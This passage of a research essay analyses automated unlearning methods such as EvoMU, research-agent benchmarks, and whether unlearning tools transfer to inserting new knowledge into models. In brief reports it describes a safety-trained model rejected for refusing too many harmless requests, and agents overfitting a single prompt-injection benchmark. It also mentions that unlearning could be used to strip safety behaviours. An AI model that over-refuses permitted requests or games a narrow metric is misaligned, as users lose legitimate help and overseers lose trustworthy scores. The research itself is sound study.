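where *z* is an answer's average log-probability per token in the model being trained, *z*⁰ is the same figure in the original model, and *f* and *r* mark the forget and retain sets. Batorski and Swoboda say that the comparison with the original model keeps training stable. But the original model is frozen, so the two *z*⁰ terms are constants and don't affect the updates. What remains is gradient difference, with the forget term counting 1.5 times as much as the retain term. The loss chosen for removing ten TOFU authors reduces to gradient difference too, with a factor of 1.2.

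The loss for removing twenty authors is more original. Let *r*_f be an answer's typical token probability divided by its value before unlearning, and let *r*_r be the same ratio for an answer to keep. The loss and the gradient of its forget term are

$$\ell=r_f-0.6\,r_r,\qquad \nabla r_f=r_f\,\nabla z_f$$

An answer whose ratio has fallen to 0.1 gets only a tenth of the original push. Training therefore concentrates on the answers the model has not yet unlearned, much as NPO does.

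The table compares EvoMU with SimNPO and, where one exists, a model retrained without the forget set. A good unlearning method should score close to the retrained model. Scores for MUSE and WMDP are percentages, except privacy leakage, for which zero is best.

| Benchmark and measure | SimNPO | EvoMU | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, ten authors: overlap on forgotten authors | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
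| TOFU, ten authors: overlap on kept authors | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| TOFU, twenty authors: overlap on forgotten authors | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| TOFU, twenty authors: overlap on kept authors | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| MUSE news: copying of forgotten articles | 2.3 | 18.6 | 20.8 |
| MUSE news: recall of forgotten facts | 44.8 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| MUSE news: privacy leakage | 72.9 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| MUSE news: recall of kept facts | 39.7 | 48.0 | 53.8 |
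| MUSE books: recall of forgotten facts | 0.0 | 7.3 | 28.9 |
| MUSE books: recall of kept facts | 48.3 | 53.6 | 74.5 |
| WMDP: biosecurity accuracy | 25 | 25 | – |
| WMDP: MMLU accuracy | 44 | 53 | – |

EvoMU's best result is on the ten-author task, where the model kept far more about the other authors than it did with SimNPO. The published gradient-difference baseline scored only 0.42 on those other authors. Since EvoMU's loss is also a form of gradient difference, the gain must come from something other than a new formula, perhaps the balance between the terms, the training length or the LoRA settings. Batorski and Swoboda argue that their search does more than tune known losses, but their control tuned SimNPO, not gradient difference.

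The score that guides the search also rewards forgetting too much. A model that has never seen the ten authors still gives answers that partly overlap with the correct ones, because many answers share ordinary wording. EvoMU's model had no overlap, so one can tell from its answers that someone has tampered with this topic. On the twenty-author task, the paper reports that EvoMU has the highest model utility, but its figures are 0.58 for EvoMU and 0.59 for gradient difference, which forgot much less.

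On WMDP, EvoMU reduced biosecurity accuracy to chance, but MMLU accuracy fell from 65% to 53%. The comparison leaves out RMU. In Ashuach and colleagues' tests, RMU lowered a similar Llama model's MMLU accuracy by less than two points but left biosecurity accuracy at 34.5%. Applying the ten-author TOFU loss to WMDP unchanged gave a similar result, with 33% on biosecurity and 62% on MMLU. The same loss did badly on the news articles, where the model still copied 42% of the text.

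In a relearning test, the researchers finetuned the WMDP models on a fifth of the forget set. The models unlearned with NPO and SimNPO soon regained the hazardous knowledge. The EvoMU model regained hardly any for about 800 steps but ended at a similar level.

### Agents on research benchmarks

EvoMU's language model writes a single function, whereas an AI agent can edit a whole code base, run experiments and decide what to try next. Early agents were poor at unlearning. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a task from a 2023 competition on removing data from an image model. On a scale where 0 is the starting method and 100 is the best human entry, the agents' best attempts scored between −94.7 and 11.8. The lowest score came from an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which treated removing data and preserving accuracy as separate goals instead of optimizing them together.

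Newer agents do better. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six agents, all using GPT-5.4, on 18 research tasks. For unlearning, each agent started from plain gradient ascent on TOFU and had 100 steps to improve it. The score was based on the *p*-value of the test comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one. The starting *p*-value was about 10⁻¹⁶⁷, and the agents closed 79% to 97% of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

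Those percentages make the agents' results look better than they are, because gradient ascent is such a weak baseline. Closing 97% of the gap still leaves a *p*-value of about 10⁻⁵, so the best agent's models are easy to distinguish from retrained ones with the test.

The same agents also worked on two continual learning tasks, both with images. They raised accuracy by 5 to 38 percentage points on a handwritten-digit task, and by 2 to 6 points on a harder one with 100 kinds of object. Unlearning and continual learning are scored on different scales, so only the agents' rankings can be compared, not the size of their gains. The agent that did best at unlearning did worst on the digits. With only three runs per task, this is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that skill at one carries over to the other.

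*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) asked agents to beat the published baselines on another continual learning task. Across more than 20 runs, every method combined LoRA with a penalty on changing important weights, usually based on Fisher information as in EWC. The main agent, running GPT-5, reached 80.4% accuracy at best, below the 86.8% baseline it was given. Agents evidently know the standard tools for protecting old knowledge, but in these runs they recombined them without improving on them.

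Later work gives agents safety goals. *ReSI* (October 2026) describes an automated loop that develops safety training for a particular model and checks each update against a fixed set of trade-offs before accepting it.

### When safety and capability both count

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), published on Anthropic's alignment blog, shows how agents behave when they are scored on safety but must also preserve capability. Each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce one of ten problems, such as deception or sycophancy, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. None of the ten was an unlearning task, but the agents similarly had to suppress one behaviour without damaging the rest of the model.

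The agents tried to raise a combined score on three to five safety benchmarks. A separate check rejected any model that did significantly worse than the original on MMLU, arithmetic or instruction following. On all seven problems for which human researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, though the humans could not test and revise theirs.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and 63% of them protected general ability with either a KL penalty for drifting from the original model or a sample of ordinary instruction data. Unlearning uses the same two devices as retain terms. About 19% of the methods added a term that makes unwanted words less likely, which works like a forget loss. One agent also drew on continual learning and added a note to the team's shared survey about training a model on its own outputs to limit forgetting.

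The best method against deception trained only the attention layers and froze the feed-forward layers to preserve the model's factual knowledge. The agent cited work by Geva and colleagues for this choice. It relied on a general rule about where facts are stored and did not run a localization method on the model itself.

The capability check could miss drops of up to 11 to 13 percentage points, so it was too coarse to show that these protections fully worked. MMLU scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten winning methods, but instruction following got worse for all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The check also did not reward capability gains, so the experiment cannot show whether agents would have found ways to improve capability.

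In a week-long run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the submission with the highest safety score closed more than twice as much of the gap as the eventual winner, but failed the evaluation for refusing too many harmless requests. An automated search for insertion methods would need similar checks on everything the model should keep.

### What insertion can reuse

An unlearning pipeline has four parts: a locator, a forget objective, some protection for retained knowledge, and a test harness that scores the result. The table gives a judgement on each part's use for insertion. These judgements are inferences from separate experiments, since few researchers have tried the same tool for both removal and insertion.

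| Part | Replacing an old fact | Adding an entirely new fact |
|---|---|---|
| Locator | Usable unchanged | Usable only to find weights to avoid |
| Forget objective | Usable with a new target | Not usable |
| Protection of retained knowledge | Usable unchanged | Usable unchanged |
| Test harness | Usable with new target answers | Usable with new target answers and harder tests |

When an editing method replaces a fact, it can run a locator on the old answer. *HiEdit* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to choose the layers most relevant to each edit, instead of changing the same layers every time. For a new fact, importance scores can still show which weights to avoid changing, as in the agents' continual learning methods. EvoMU doesn't help here because it trains LoRA matrices without localizing anything.

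The forget objective is the hardest part to reuse, but it can still help replace a fact. Ni and colleagues, for example, subtracted old facts before training on new ones. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) introduces an editor that retrieves the new fact, puts it in the prompt and lowers the probability of the model's old answers, without retraining. Researchers also adapted RMU's objective to add something by replacing its random target with a concept vector.

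For a new fact, one might try reversing the sign of the forget term. With EvoMU's WMDP loss, this gives

$$\ell=-1.5\,z_{\text{new}}-z_r+\text{constant}$$

which is ordinary finetuning with some old examples mixed in. Reversing the twenty-author loss would probably work worse than ordinary finetuning. Suppose two new answers both start with a typical token probability of 0.1, and one rises to 0.5. Its ratio is now 5 while the other's is still 1, so training would push five times as hard on the fact the model has nearly learned. The weighting that focuses unlearning on stubborn facts would make insertion neglect them. This follows from the formula, and nobody appears to have tested it.

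Methods for protecting retained knowledge are the easiest to carry over from unlearning to insertion, because they do not depend on what is being changed. AlphaEdit's projection and the ordinary web pages in synthetic document finetuning both provide this protection during insertion. When adding new facts, *LOKI* (2026) protects earlier knowledge by projecting updates onto a null space computed from the model's weights.

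EvoMU found one candidate for this part. Its loss for the Harry Potter books includes the term

$$0.3\,\max(z_r^{0}-z_r,\;0)$$

which penalizes the model only when an answer it should keep becomes less likely than it was originally. The term doesn't mention the forget set, so it could go straight into an insertion loss. But its effect is modest. The rest of the loss already rewards these answers with a weight of 1, and the extra term raises this to 1.3 when an answer slips below its original probability.

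The test harness can also measure insertion if questions about the forget set test recall instead of forgetting. Questions about retained knowledge need no change. Researchers have already used TOFU this way, checking whether a removable memory could learn the invented authors before deleting them. In LACUNA, Boglioni and colleagues used masks to insert personal details into chosen weights so that they could test removal, which also showed how many weights a model needs to learn those details.

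EvoMU's search could look for insertion methods if someone changed the score. Some of the losses its language model proposed made the forget-set answers more likely, as insertion requires, and the search discarded them only because the score rewarded forgetting.

An insertion harness also needs more varied tests. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimize for a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% and −12% on two others. Agents that optimized only for recall of a fact's original wording might likewise find methods that make models memorize sentences. The agents would also need to search over training data, not only losses, because in synthetic document finetuning the variety of the documents strongly affected how widely models used a fact.

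### Which field borrowed from which

The histories of AlphaEdit and EWC suggest that methods for removing knowledge have borrowed from methods for adding it more than the reverse. Batorski and Swoboda count model editing as one of the three main families of unlearning methods. Automated safety research has borrowed too. *ReSI* cites AIDE and AlphaEvolve, systems that search for better programs, among the advances that motivated its approach.

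There are fewer examples of unlearning research being used for editing or insertion than of the reverse. The clearest is the use of TOFU, an unlearning benchmark, to test insertion. The editor that suppresses old answers has the same aim as a forget objective, but that similarity alone doesn't show that the idea came from unlearning.

### The argument over capability externalities

Li and colleagues state that unlearning inherently reduces what a model can do, which supports the view that removing knowledge advances only safety. Their statement reasonably describes the finished model, which should know less. It does not cover the code, tests and ideas that researchers produce while developing it, which other people can use for other purposes.

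The opposing view rests on those shared tools. Batorski and Swoboda suspect that searches like theirs could find better solutions in many similar applications, though they do not name knowledge insertion. They also warn that unlearning has harmful uses, but their example is removing a model's safety behaviours, which would make it more dangerous without making it more capable. *PostTrainBench* (2026) addresses capability more directly. It tests whether agents can carry out post-training, reports that they already outperform expert teams on some narrow targets, and says that even partial automation could speed up capability development in focused areas.

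One could reply that insertion research is larger and would advance without help from unlearning. None of these papers makes the argument outright, but some of their remarks support it. Liu and colleagues call repeated knowledge editing "a significant and growing focus of research". *LOKI* and *HiEdit* point to the high cost of retraining, which gives developers a commercial reason to fund this work regardless of progress in unlearning. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may progress more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get.

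The reply is fairly convincing for tools that locate knowledge and tools that protect retained knowledge, since most of them came from editing and continual learning. But automated unlearning research could still speed up work on insertion that would happen anyway, and none of these sources estimates by how much.

The reply is less convincing for research agents. An agent that gets better at designing and running unlearning experiments could probably work on insertion with little modification. That would be a capability externality, but it would come from building better research agents, and the same concern would apply if they had practised on another safety problem.

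### How to measure the transfer

None of the automated research studies discussed above tested an unlearning method found by an AI system on insertion. Batorski and Swoboda reused a loss only on other unlearning benchmarks. Zou and colleagues gave the same agents both kinds of task, but the agents started each from separate code.

Earlier results give reason to doubt that methods will transfer. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work out how to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between the two models, compared with 23% for methods the researchers had tuned by hand. One of two leading methods carried over to both mathematics and coding, while the other failed on coding. When the researchers tried a method on Anthropic's production training system, the gain was no larger than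 noise. These tests all involved versions of the same weak-to-strong problem, and going from removing knowledge to inserting it is a bigger change.

A direct experiment could work like this:

1. Run an automated search on an unlearning task and save the best method for protecting retained knowledge, along with any locator it finds.
2. Run a second search with the same budget, but score it on inserting invented facts.
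3. Insert a fresh set of facts in three ways: with standard finetuning that mixes in old examples, with the tools from the unlearning search, and with the tools from the insertion search. Give all three the same amount of tuning.
4. Test whether each model recalls the facts, uses them in related tasks, defends them when challenged and keeps its older knowledge, both after one round of insertion and after many.

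If *S* is the combined score, the share of the possible gain that transfers is

$$T=\frac{S_{\text{unlearning search}}-S_{\text{standard}}}{S_{\text{insertion search}}-S_{\text{standard}}}$$

If standard finetuning scored 60, the tools from the unlearning search 63 and the tools from the insertion search 72, *T* would be 3/12, or 0.25, meaning that searching on unlearning provided a quarter of the benefit of searching on insertion directly. A value near zero would support the view that unlearning research does little for capability, and a value near 1 would support the concern about shared tools, provided the insertion search had clearly beaten standard finetuning.

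If each search took as long as EvoMU's, the two together would need at most about 80 GPU-hours, which is little enough for researchers to repeat the experiment with several models and sets of facts.
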